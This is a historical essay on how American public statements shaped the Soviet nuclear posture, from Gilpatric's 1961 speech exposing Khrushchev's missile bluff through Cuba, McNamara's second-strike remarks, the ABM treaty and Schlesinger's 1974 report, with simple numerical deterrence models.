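The dangerous period was when Washington knew the truth and Moscow did not realise it. The earlier bargaining model, with a prize worth 100 and a war cost of 10 for each side, shows why. Suppose the Soviet chance of winning a war is 0.2, but Washington believes it is 0.5. Washington will concede up to 60 to avoid fighting, and Khrushchev, who knows this, can demand nearly that much. Once Washington learns the true figure, it will concede no more than 30. If Khrushchev does not know that the estimate has changed, he will keep demanding close to 60. When Washington refuses, he will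 mistake this for a bargaining tactic and press harder, perhaps by blocking a road to Berlin.

Washington corrects Khrushchev's mistake by revealing what it knows. War is worth only 10 to him in this example, so any settlement that gives him between 10 and 30 is better for both sides than fighting. The numbers are invented, and no one can sensibly assign a chance of winning to a nuclear war. But the example shows how exposing a bluff can reduce the risk of war even when the bluffer learns nothing new about either side's weapons.

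The Gilpatric speech also differs from cases in which a state reveals a secret weapon. Knowing that the United States had counted their missiles correctly did not help Soviet engineers cancel the American advantage. The Soviets could only hide their missiles better or build the force that Khrushchev had pretended to have, which would take years.

Gilpatric spoke only of retaliation, but Soviet leaders could draw a more frightening conclusion from the same evidence. A force that could do so much damage after absorbing an attack could do far more if it struck first. According to Naftali, Russian records show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking a first-strike capability of their own. The American belief in the missile gap had given the Soviet Union some protection. Soviet leaders now had to assume that the Pentagon knew how few missiles it would have to destroy.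 Penkovsky's reports and satellite pictures had also shown it where many of the sites were.

If Washington had told only Khrushchev that it knew he was bluffing about his missiles, the NATO governments would have gone on believing in Soviet missiles that did not exist, and Gilpatric would have had no public figures to take to Europe. The public speech reached both audiences at once, but it humiliated Khrushchev during his party congress, where his defence minister felt obliged to answer within two days. The historian Michael Beschloss, whom Hawkins quotes, thought the speech broke Kennedy's own rule against backing an enemy into a dangerous corner.

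## What the Gilpatric speech changed: Berlin, Soviet arms and Cuba

Khrushchev had already retreated on Berlin four days before Gilpatric spoke. Since June 1961 he had threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year and give it control of Western access to West Berlin. In his report to the party congress on 17 October, he said he would not insist on that deadline if the West showed it was ready to settle the German question. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) called this a formal withdrawal of the deadline, probably meant to answer Western objections to negotiating under threat.

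The dates matter because admirers of the speech credit it with easing the Berlin crisis, while critics blame it for Soviet nuclear tests and the missiles Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962.

### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Could the speech have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 1961 | Khrushchev drops the treaty deadline and announces a 50-megaton test | No, he acted four days earlier |
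| 21 October | Gilpatric speaks in Virginia | |
| 22 October | East German guards demand papers from an American diplomat entering East Berlin | Very unlikely |
| 22 or 23 October | The Soviet defence minister accuses the United States of planning a surprise attack | Yes |
| 27 to 28 October | American and Soviet tanks face each other in Berlin | Unlikely, though it may have affected how they behaved |
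| 30 October | The Soviet Union explodes the announced bomb | Only if Khrushchev would otherwise have cancelled it |
| May 1962 | Soviet leaders approve sending missiles to Cuba | Possibly, as one cause among several |

The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, was plainly replying to Gilpatric when he told the congress that the imperialists seemed to be planning "a surprise nuclear attack on the U.S.S.R. and the socialist countries" (quoted in Hawkins). He had reason to say this whether or not he believed it, because it turned the delegates' attention from Soviet weakness to American aggression.

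Ellsberg also blames the speech for the tests. CounterPunch's *Doomsday ex Machina* (2020), an earlier review by Hawkins, quotes him as writing that Khrushchev's "first reaction" was to go ahead with a 30-megaton explosion two days later, and soon afterwards with one of 58 megatons. But when Gilpatric spoke, the test series was already under way and Khrushchev had announced the bomb that would end it. At most the speech hardened his decision to carry on. Fred Kempe argues in the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* that Kennedy approved the speech in response to that announcement. That is possible, but the speech came only four days later, a short time for so many officials to draft and clear it, so they had probably started before the congress opened.

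The tank confrontation grew out of a quarrel over whether American officials had to show identity papers to East German guards. Nothing connects the guards' first demand to Gilpatric's speech in Virginia the day before. Five days after that demand, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing point between the American and Soviet sectors, and both governments pulled them back within a day. Soviet leaders had heard Gilpatric's warning by then, but even without it they had little wish to fight over identity papers.

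### Berlin after the speech

The speech can be credited with discouraging Khrushchev from setting another Berlin deadline, even if it did not cause his retreat of 17 October. He had set one in November 1958 and let it pass, then set another in 1961, and he could have set a third. He told the congress that he could not postpone the treaty for ever and would sign it with or without the West. He also claimed that the socialist countries were stronger than their enemies, which CIA analysts took as a sign that he still expected to win concessions. Gilpatric publicly undermined this claim of superior strength.

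According to Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, the administration thought Khrushchev would "very probably bring the world dangerously close to war" if he went on assuming that Americans believed in the missile gap. Kahan and Long quote this in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972) and argue that the Berlin crisis showed many Soviet officials that they could no longer keep up the myth of their superiority or win political concessions with it.

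Kempe adds that Kennedy had reason to hurry, because he had approved a large reinforcement of American forces in Europe but worried that Khrushchev might act before the troops were in place. A speech about nuclear forces that already existed could deter Khrushchev in the meantime. Gilpatric said the speech also helped him in his talks with allied ministers. Khrushchev never carried out his threat to give East Germany control of the access routes, and the Western garrisons stayed.

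The Berlin Wall offers a simpler explanation for much of this. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) concludes that the Soviet challenge over Berlin came mainly from concern about East Germany's survival. Its skilled workers and professionals were leaving through West Berlin until the East German government closed the border in August 1961, more than two months before the speech. The Spectator's *The Other Conference* (1961), published the day before Gilpatric spoke, already found Khrushchev "comparatively reassuring" on Berlin. In the magazine's view, the firm Western line of recent months had worked, and he might now be content with holding East Berlin.

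Soviet pressure on Berlin continued after the speech, and in early 1962 Soviet aircraft interfered with Western flights to the city. Kennedy later suspected that his efforts to strengthen deterrence had stiffened Khrushchev's position on Berlin, and Lebow and Stein report that Soviet officials have since confirmed this. In October 1962, on the day Kennedy announced that he had found the missiles in Cuba, the Presidium, the ruling body of the Soviet party, met to discuss further steps on both Cuba and Berlin, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Session of 22-23 October 1962* (2022).

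Lebow and Stein cite a warning from Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied American nuclear threats, that when a state does what its rival wanted, the threat may have worked, or the state may never have planned to do anything else. Gilpatric's speech may well have discouraged Khrushchev from setting a third deadline, but if the Wall had already given him most of what he needed, he would have behaved in much the same way without the speech.

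### Did Soviet leaders have reason to fear an attack?

Malinovsky's accusation was exaggerated, but American officials had considered striking first more seriously than the public knew. On 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy heard a briefing from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides.

In 1994, The American Prospect published notes on this meeting that Colonel Howard Burris, Vice President Lyndon Johnson's military aide, had written for Johnson. The magazine argued that the officers had presented a plan for an American surprise attack in late 1963, when the American lead in missiles would be large enough for one to succeed. According to the notes, Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles said an attack in the winter of 1962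 would be much less effective because it would involve considerably fewer missiles. Kennedy told those present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting.

Parts of the subcommittee's report, which the National Security Archive published twenty years later, undermine this reading. According to the Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the report described a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, followed by American retaliation. In this scenario, the attack killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. A month later, 67 million people were dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. Dulles's remark fits this scenario too, since he may have meant Soviet missiles, which American intelligence still expected to increase in number. However, Kennedy's question about pre-emption can only have been about an American attack.

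The briefing was therefore not a first-strike plan, but the National Security Archive notes that American war planning had included pre-emption, which means attacking because the enemy seems about to attack, since well before 1962. The subcommittee's 1962 report modelled an American pre-emptive attack and judged that the United States would come out ahead, despite millions of deaths on both sides. Its 1963 report found that neither country could escape very severe damage, even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a nuclear stalemate.

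*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) draws on an article by Fred Kaplan to show that in 1961 White House officials, and briefly Kennedy himself, considered proposals for a limited nuclear first strike. Lebow and Stein (1995) had written that American leaders of this period never considered a preventive war. Both statements can be true, because a limited strike in a war already under way over Berlin would differ from an unprovoked attack in peacetime, though the difference would not have reassured Soviet generals.

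Soviet leaders probably did not know about these discussions. The July briefing first reached the press in *Look* magazine on 21 November 1961, a month after Malinovsky spoke. The American forces themselves and what Washington now knew were more visible sources of Soviet fear. Kahan and Long explain that the Soviet missiles were few and "soft", meaning that they had little protection against a nearby explosion. Bomber bases were vulnerable too. Soviet leaders began to fear that the United States was acquiring a counterforce capability large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate. In early 1962 Kennedy said that in some circumstances the United States must be prepared to use nuclear weapons first, and Khrushchev and Malinovsky took this as intimidation.

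Malinovsky could be much calmer in private. At a Presidium meeting in October 1962, he doubted that the Americans could launch a lightning attack on Cuba at that moment and suspected that Kennedy's radio address was an election stunt. He was talking only about Cuba, but his remarks are a reason to doubt that his public accusation a year earlier was his considered judgment.

### From the exposed bluff to Cuba

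Washington exposed Khrushchev's bluff before his long-range missiles were ready, so he needed real missiles to frighten anyone. This is a stronger case against the speech than the claim that it wounded his pride, because it explains why he chose missiles.

Khrushchev could have tried to build ICBMs faster, but Kahan and Long argue that a crash programme would have been extremely expensive and would have added little security, because existing Soviet missiles were slow to launch and easy to destroy. He also wanted to spend the money on other things. But he did have many shorter-range missiles. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963) records that American intelligence eventually identified about 675 launch positions in the Soviet Union for missiles with ranges of roughly 1,900 and 4,100 kilometres. Most of these missiles could reach only Europe and Asia from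 the Soviet Union, but from Cuba they could reach the United States.

Lebow and Stein base their criticism on documents and on interviews with Soviet and American officials. The Soviet officials said that the growth of American strategic forces, the American missiles in Turkey, and "assertions of nuclear superiority" had made them increasingly insecure. Kennedy regarded these measures as prudent and defensive, but Lebow and Stein argue that the measures convinced Khrushchev he needed to protect both the Soviet Union and Cuba. They also hold Khrushchev partly responsible, because his own threats and false claims had led Kennedy to expand the American programme.

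Lebow and Stein also argue that before the crisis Khrushchev was confident that even a small Soviet arsenal would deter Kennedy from attacking, but worried that the United States would use its superiority to extract political concessions. If they are right, the Gilpatric speech mattered for more than the facts it disclosed, because Khrushchev could have seen the speech itself as political pressure.

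Ellsberg came to share the critical view. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, he later wrote that in October 1961 he had done his part in "greasing the skids toward the Cuban missile crisis". He had thought Soviet leaders were bluffing, and he took half a century to see how easily they could have read his warning about the Berlin roads as a first-strike threat. The Press Democrat's *Close to Home* summarises his account more bluntly, presenting the deployment in Cuba as a humiliated Khrushchev's retaliation.

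Ellsberg is a good witness to what he meant, but he had no special access to Khrushchev's reasons. He is also more careful than the summary, writing that the missiles were meant to counter American claims of superiority "among other aims".

Khrushchev described some of those other aims in his memoirs. He wrote that he thought of the deployment while visiting Bulgaria in May 1962, and that the missiles would protect Cuba and help even out the balance of power. Naftali and the Russian historian Aleksandr Fursenko, who worked from Soviet archives, also connect the decision with both Cuba's safety and the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles. The memoirs and interviews share a weakness because the speakers knew how the crisis had ended, and protecting a small ally was a more attractive explanation than repairing the damage from a failed bluff.

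### Other explanations for the deployment

Khrushchev said throughout the crisis that he wanted to defend Cuba from an American invasion. The Bay of Pigs landing had taken place only a year and a half earlier, and he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. If defending Cuba was his main aim, the speech had little to do with the deployment, because Cuba would have been in the same danger without the speech. But weapons of much shorter range could be used against an invasion force. According to Hawkins, the Soviet Union secretly sent more than a hundred tactical nuclear weapons to the island for that purpose, and the defence of Cuba does not easily explain why Khrushchev also sent missiles that could reach American cities.

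The American missiles in Turkey gave Khrushchev both a grievance and a precedent. Kahan and Long point out that American bombers had ringed the Soviet Union for over a decade, later joined by missiles in Turkey, Italy and Britain, while the Soviet Union had never based nuclear weapons abroad. At the height of the crisis, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its missiles from Turkey. This shows that he wanted them gone, but he proposed the trade only after asking for a promise not to invade Cuba, so he may have noticed the opportunity late.

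Kahan and Long say most analysts had concluded that Khrushchev mainly wanted to improve the strategic balance quickly, and they agree. The size of the gain depends on which weapons are counted. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could attack the United States with at most 350 nuclear weapons, against an American force of about 3,500. Lebow and Stein estimate that the Cuban deployment would have added fewer than 60 warheads, reducing the American advantage from 10 to 1 to about 8.5 to 1. Counting only ballistic missiles, however, Kahan and Long say the deployment doubled the number of warheads the Soviet Union could deliver. This doubling may have mattered more to Khrushchev, who had spent years encouraging the world to measure power by such missiles. Kennedy also thought the deployment would change the political balance, because appearances "contribute to reality".

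Other possible motives were to prepare for a future move on Berlin, to strengthen Soviet influence in Latin America, and to improve Khrushchev's standing among his colleagues, who had criticised his handling of the missile gap. Most of these motives are compatible. The speech is relevant mainly to the motives involving the strategic balance and Khrushchev's prestige, and even these had other possible causes.

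### Separating the speech from the forces

Without Gilpatric's speech, the United States would still have had the same missiles and bombers and would have kept adding to them, so Soviet planners would have had to prepare for a growing American force anyway. Kennedy had tripled the rate of Polaris submarine construction and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles while the missile gap still seemed possible. Kahan and Long note that he kept to this programme after the gap had disappeared. McNamara justified it as a hedge in case the Soviet Union later used its factories to build a large force. In his interview with the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later asked for 2,000, before he and McNamara recommended 1,000.

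Moscow could also have learned from Alsop's column and the NATO briefings that its bluff had failed. Gilpatric told WGBH that his speech was the culmination of several statements by McNamara, himself and Paul Nitze, another senior Pentagon official. More statements followed the speech. Soviet officials who spoke decades later of American "assertions" of superiority may have been remembering a year of such statements, not just Gilpatric's speech. McNamara's June 1962 speech about aiming at military targets instead of cities added to Soviet fears, but Soviet leaders had approved the Cuban deployment the month before.

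Gilpatric's speech added an official public statement that the United States knew it was ahead and would act on that knowledge in Berlin. Kahan and Long suggest that he went further than he needed to expose the bluff, because he also stressed how devastating American retaliation would be. They suspect that the administration hoped to coerce Moscow. The administration could perhaps have corrected the Soviet misunderstanding with less emphasis on superiority. That might have made the news less humiliating, but Khrushchev would still have been short of missiles.

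In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Hilsman later called the discovery of the missiles in Cuba a great success, but he traced one American intelligence failure to the reversal of the missile gap a year earlier. American officials knew that Khrushchev could no longer benefit from the belief that he had missiles he did not have, and they had good reason to ask how he might replace that advantage.

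### Soviet missile numbers after 1961

The Soviet ICBM force grew quickly after the speech, from a very low base. The figures below for 1961 and 1962 come from Parkinson and Potter, and the rest from the American estimate of October 1963.

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | later analysis |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | later analysis |
| 1 October 1963 | 105 to 120 | estimate at the time |
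| Mid-1964 | 205 to 235 | forecast |
| Mid-1965 | 250 to 350 | forecast |
| Mid-1969 | 400 to 700 | forecast |

Most of the early part of this growth cannot have been a response to Gilpatric's speech. By October 1963 American analysts had found 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction, and the Soviet Union had begun work on all 18 before December 1961. Even if work on a few started in the weeks after the speech, the Soviets must have chosen the sites and planned the work earlier. This agrees with Naftali, who dates Khrushchev's decision to invest in missiles to late 1959, and with Penkovsky, who warned in the spring of 1961 that the missiles would come.

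The programme also slowed after the speech. According to the State Department estimate, deployment was interrupted in the summer and autumn of 1962, mainly for technical reasons. The SS-8 missile had persistent problems, and engineers were probably modifying the more successful SS-7. The analysts thought Soviet planners had made important new decisions that year, but saw no sign that the planners wanted to match the number of American missiles and bombers or to be able to destroy the American force in a single blow. The analysts expected steady improvement without a crash programme.

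This forecast was too low, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of the later build-up followed from Khrushchev's humiliating withdrawal from Cuba and how much would have happened anyway under the leaders who removed him in 1964. The speech could have influenced these later missiles more easily than the first 18 complexes because, according to the 1963 estimate, any new type the Soviet Union hoped to deploy in large numbers during the 1960s had to be in development already or about to enter it. That puts many of the decisions within a year or two of the speech. But it also puts them close to the Cuban crisis and the deployment of hundreds of Minuteman missiles, either of which would have given Soviet planners ample reason to build.

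## American statements that both sides could retaliate, 1962 to 1974

American forces grew so quickly in the early 1960s that Soviet leaders feared losing their missiles to a first strike. In late 1962, American defense officials began to say publicly that the Soviet Union would eventually be able to retaliate even after such a strike, and that this might be a good thing. They worried about what a frightened government might do in a crisis.

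### Why a rival's security can be useful

Suppose states A and B each have 100 single-warhead missiles. If the missiles are above ground, which strategists call "soft", an attacking warhead has a 90% chance of destroying one. Missiles in underground silos, which strategists call "hard", are much more difficult to destroy. The Pentagon's rule of thumb in 1962 was that the Soviet Union would need eight missiles to knock out one American silo, according to a magazine article that Grogan (1962), an assistant to the director of the CIA, sent to the agency's deputy director.

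If A fires all its missiles at B's, B has 10 left if they are soft and 88 if they are hard. Suppose B's leaders suspect an attack is coming and care only about how many warheads land on their country. They can fire first at A's missiles and face retaliation from those that survive, or they can wait and hope no attack comes.

| | Both sides' missiles soft | Both sides' missiles hard |
|---|---|---|
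| Missiles a state keeps after a first strike | 10 | 88 |
| Warheads that land on B if it fires first | 10 | 88 |
| Warheads that land on B if it waits and A attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of attack above which firing first does less harm | 10% | 88% |

With soft missiles, B will certainly receive 10 warheads in return if it fires first, and will receive 100 with probability q if it waits. B can therefore expect less harm from firing first whenever q is above 0.1, and a faulty radar warning might be enough to convince its leaders that q is that high. With hard missiles, q would have to be above 0.88. A's leaders can make the same calculation and know that B's leaders are making it, so when one government becomes more afraid of an attack, the other has more reason to fear one too.

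Some of the pressure remains if only A's missiles are hard. B then gains little protection by firing first, but if it waits and A attacks, it will have only 10 missiles left. B's leaders may decide to launch as soon as radar shows incoming missiles, or to let local commanders fire without orders. Both policies make an accidental war more likely. A would suffer in that war, so A has reason to want B's missiles to be hard too.

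The disadvantage for A is that it gives up any hope of limiting the damage by destroying B's missiles. The United States faced a second disadvantage, because its European allies would have new reason to doubt that it would risk its own cities for theirs.

Soviet leaders could judge for themselves how well their silos would withstand an attack, but they could not be sure what American officials believed about the silos or planned to do about them. To discourage a Soviet attack, American officials said that the United States could retaliate after any such attack, as Gilpatric had claimed in October 1961. They also said that the United States accepted that the Soviet Union could do the same, which could calm Soviet fears of an American attack.

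### The Ann Arbor speech and the Alsop interview

In 1962 McNamara announced a policy that undermined the second message. On 9 June he told graduates at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor that the American goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, 2011). The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities.

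The difficulty was that an attack on missiles is most useful before they are launched. In *Promise and Power*, her biography of McNamara, Shapley (1993) writes that the Kremlin and other critics asked why Washington would wait for the Soviet Union to fire first. The US Air Force made matters worse by using the policy to justify more missiles and even a first-strike strategy. According to Shapley, McNamara was backing away from the policy almost as soon as he announced it.

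In the autumn McNamara gave an interview to Stewart Alsop, the brother of the columnist who had reported the end of the missile gap. The *Saturday Evening Post* published it with a long article by Alsop in its issue of 1 December 1962. Alsop had information that the Soviet Union was preparing to put its missiles in hard silos, and he asked about the day when it would have a sure second-strike capability. In the article he wrote that McNamara's answer "boils down to 'the sooner, the better.'"

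Those four words caused a sensation, but they are Alsop's summary and do not appear in the printed interview. McNamara said only that "you might have a more stable 'balance of terror'" once both sides could survive an attack. He also gave a different reason from the one in the example above. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States at the time, it would have nothing left for a second blow, so it would probably fire at cities and military targets together. With a secure reserve, it could hold some missiles back, and both sides might spare each other's cities.

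McNamara had reason to think he could not prevent the change. Shapley describes an intelligence review that Kennedy heard on 9 July 1962. It found that the Soviet Union would harden some of its missile sites and might build more missile submarines. It also found that a Soviet attack on American cities could kill 88 million people even with civil defence.

Soviet ICBMs were still vulnerable to an American attack in 1965. The Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a secret draft memorandum from McNamara to President Johnson, counted 146 soft Soviet ICBM launchers and 78 hard ones in mid-1965, against 854 American launchers. If an attacker needs one missile for a soft launcher and eight for a hard one, the United States would have needed 146 + 624, or 770 missiles, to attack them all. On paper, it had enough to leave the Soviet Union with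 about 15 working ICBMs. For mid-1970 the memorandum forecast 460 to 650 hard launchers. Attacking those would have taken 3,680 to 5,200 missiles, and the United States planned to have 1,054. This calculation leaves out bombers, submarines and missiles that fail in flight, and uses a rule that the Pentagon made for Soviet missiles. But it shows why the silos mattered so much to Soviet security, and why McNamara's attitude to them was newsworthy.

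American voters, allied governments and Soviet officials could all read the interview. The American right was aghast that a secretary of defense wanted the enemy to be able to retaliate. But Soviet readers would have found that remark among many others that stressed American strength. McNamara also told Alsop that the American margin of superiority was larger than any error in the estimates, and that exposing the missile gap as a myth had made it possible "to take a firm line with our adversaries". Grogan's covering note at the CIA cited the passages on American superiority and the missile gap but omitted the balance of terror.

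Alsop asked McNamara whether the Ann Arbor speech implied striking first. McNamara replied that a sure second-strike capability left "no pressure on us whatsoever to preempt". This is the reasoning in the table, but it could reassure Soviet leaders only if they believed that American leaders feared the missiles a first strike would miss. Alsop gave a reason for such fear in his article, writing that even if an American strike destroyed nine tenths of the Soviet force, the rest could destroy the major cities of Europe and America.

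The Soviet Union went on building silos, but it had been preparing to do so before the interview, so the construction does not show whether McNamara reassured anyone in Moscow.

### Telling Moscow about the locks

The same month, American officials disclosed that they had made it harder for their own forces to fire nuclear weapons. On 6 June 1962, three days before the Ann Arbor speech, Kennedy had decided to buy coded locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), was secret. The locks, which engineers later called permissive action links, prevented anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority.

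Washington first wanted the locks because it feared misuse by its allies and its own soldiers. Documents at the National Security Archive describe the aim as preventing "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Soviet leaders also had an interest in the locks, because an unauthorised launch from West Germany would have hit the Soviet Union.

Alsop's article mentioned an electronic "permissive link" in one sentence. On 19 December John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, discussed such safeguards at an international arms control symposium in Ann Arbor. The Michigan Daily (1962), the University of Michigan's student newspaper, reported that he distinguished between telling a soldier "you may not" through rules and "you can not" through physical devices. One rule required at least two responsible people to be present whenever anyone handled a nuclear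 weapon. McNaughton presented these measures as restraints that the United States could adopt without negotiating.

In the example, hard silos raise the level of suspicion at which firing first makes sense. Locks reduce the suspicion itself, because a rival who knows about them has less reason to fear that a rogue officer will start a war. Announcing the locks also revealed little that an enemy could use, because anyone who learns that a weapon has a lock still needs the code. The one danger was that Soviet planners might hope to paralyse the whole American force by killing the president. Alsop addressed this too in his article, describing duplicate communications and steps to keep a civilian successor alive.

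McNaughton then discussed wars that begin through misjudgment. He said that the only way to break the cycle of "reciprocal fear" of surprise attack was for at least one side to have time to wait. For that side, an enemy first strike would not be decisive. This condition is weaker than McNamara's, because the United States could meet it alone. At the same symposium, William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, said that the country had not come out of the Cuban crisis with a "nuclear superiority complex".

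Soviet officials could not inspect American warheads to check the claim about locks, but criticism from American allies provided some independent evidence for it. In WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, McNamara recalled that Europeans criticised the United States for "locking up the weapons". They would have had little reason to complain if the locks did not work. It is unclear how much of this criticism Soviet officials noticed.

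### Kosygin at Glassboro

By 1967 the argument had shifted to missile defences. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, using an interceptor it had shown at a parade there in 1964, according to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American briefing to NATO. Soviet leaders saw such defences as weapons that protected people, but McNamara thought they could make war more likely.

Suppose that A and B have hard missiles, as in the earlier example, and that each also has a defence that can stop 80 warheads. If B waits and A attacks with 100, 20 get through. If B fires first, A has only 88 left to send, and 8 get through. B can therefore expect fewer warheads to reach it if it fires first whenever the chance of attack is above 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. Without defences, the threshold was 88 per cent. Defences work best against a force that has already been hit, so they reward the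 side that strikes first. Each side can protect its ability to retaliate by building 80 more missiles, but then both have paid for defences and missiles and gained nothing. McNamara judged in his 1965 memorandum that the Soviet Union could cancel American efforts to limit damage at substantially less extra cost than the United States would spend on them.

American officials put this argument to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, when he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Kosygin had heard a similar argument in London that February, when British ministers raised the dangers of missile defences with him, according to notes at the National Security Archive (1967). At Glassboro, Johnson said he had held back from authorising a full American system to leave room for talks, and asked more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives.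 Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

Kosygin also disliked the way the Americans argued. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) reports that he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin took this as a commercial approach to the problem. Johnson replied that he wanted to discuss both kinds of weapon and that Kosygin had misunderstood.

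On the second day McNamara made the case himself over lunch, which ended before he had finished. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to an American memorandum from August (National Security Archive, 1967), a Soviet diplomat said privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak to a large audience, because it had inhibited him. The diplomat said McNamara had been much more convincing when the two of them talked alone.

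The audience probably affected Kosygin too, since a Soviet prime minister could hardly concede in front of his own delegation and the American president that his country's defences were a mistake. The diplomat added that he found it hard to argue about the subject because opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The American who wrote the memorandum took these opponents to be the Soviet military and concluded that the Soviet government had been debating the question at length. If so, the American argument had reached people in Moscow who could use it, whatever Kosygin himself thought of it.

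### The San Francisco speech

Three months later, in a speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco, McNamara gave the first message in more detail than any earlier official (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*). He called the American ability to do unacceptable damage in retaliation "assured destruction". He said that American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

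A Soviet analyst could calculate from these figures that the United States could lose more than four fifths of its alert weapons and still deliver 400, provided that the survivors reached their targets. McNamara also listed the forces behind the total: 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 bombers. Soviet satellites could count the silos, and Soviet intelligence could count submarines as they left port.

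He concluded that the Soviet Union did not have a first-strike capability and could not get one. He believed that it was not seriously trying to, but said its intentions were in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate regardless. Elsewhere in the speech, he acknowledged that the Soviet Union could also destroy the United States after absorbing an American first strike.

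But McNamara used the same speech to announce that the United States would build a light missile defence against China. His 1965 memorandum had considered one against small or unsophisticated attacks, at a cost of 5 to 8 billion dollars. Soviet planners had to consider whether the United States could expand the new defence, and whether it might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American strike.

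The Soviet Union responded in the summer of 1968 by agreeing to negotiate on offensive and defensive weapons together. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, which began in November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had hundreds more missiles in silos than in 1967 and could bargain as an equal, which is another possible explanation for its new interest in talks.

### The treaty of 1972

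President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two widely separated sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Such a defence could save very little against an attack by thousands of warheads, so by signing, each government undertook to leave most of its people exposed to the other's retaliation.

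The two governments admitted this only implicitly, through what they agreed in the treaty not to build. Either would have found it awkward to explain to its citizens. Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense the following year, drew the conclusion openly in *Strategic Forces* (Schlesinger, 1974), writing that the treaty had taken away an essential part of any strategy for limiting damage to the United States. He added that large defences against bombers had also lost much of their value, since they could not protect cities that were open to missiles.

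The treaty was much stronger evidence than a speech. A nationwide missile defence needs huge radars and many launch sites, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. The treaty also forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. A government that decided to build such a defence would therefore give its rival long warning, even though it could legally withdraw on six months' notice.

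The two governments may have signed the treaty for different reasons. An American official who accepted McNamara's argument would see it as protecting both sides' ability to retaliate. A Soviet general who rejected that argument could still want the treaty, because the United States was ahead in radar and computing and might otherwise have built the better defence. By signing, Moscow showed that it preferred mutual limits to a race in defences, but Soviet generals may not have come to welcome the vulnerability of their own cities.

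### Schlesinger's statement of 1974

In the Defense Department's annual report of 4 March 1974, Schlesinger wrote that neither the USSR nor the United States "has, or can hope to have" the ability to disarm the other by striking first, because each had a devastating second-strike capability and would keep it for the foreseeable future. He added that the United States could kill more than 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy more than 75 per cent of Soviet industry, even after a more brilliant attack than he thought any enemy could deliver.

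The report went to Congress with the budget, but Schlesinger also wanted Soviet and allied readers. He wrote that a "venturesome opponent" must know what American forces could do. But his main purpose was to announce more ways of attacking military targets. He argued that the president needed smaller options because threatening to destroy Soviet cities in response to a limited attack was no longer believable, since the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), he had hinted at the idea in a speech in January, and critics said it made nuclear war dangerously thinkable.

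The two halves of the report do not contradict each other, because a limited strike on a few airfields differs greatly from an attempt to destroy every Soviet missile. But accurate warheads help with both, and a Soviet planner could not tell from the warheads which one the Americans intended. Schlesinger had the same complaint about the Soviet Union, which was testing new missiles that might give it some 7,000 large ICBM warheads. He called the resulting threat to American ICBMs "impermissible", even though he had just written that no Soviet first strike could disarm the United States, because its submarines and bombers would remain. Soviet generals were therefore unlikely to be reassured by the same argument about American missiles.

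Soviet behaviour changed little. The Soviet Union began deploying the new missiles within about a year, but it had designed and tested them well before Schlesinger wrote.

### What Soviet planners could check

The American assurances required no military sacrifice, and a government planning a first strike would have said the same to keep its victim calm. McNamara did suffer some political damage at home, which makes deception a little less likely, but a state that hoped to win a nuclear war would be willing to anger a few senators.

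Soviet planners could compare the American statements with the number of Minuteman missiles, which the United States had capped at 1,000, far fewer than the Air Force had wanted. That number was consistent with the statement that the Soviet Union could retaliate, because 1,000 single-warhead missiles could not destroy the hundreds of hardened silos the Soviets were building.

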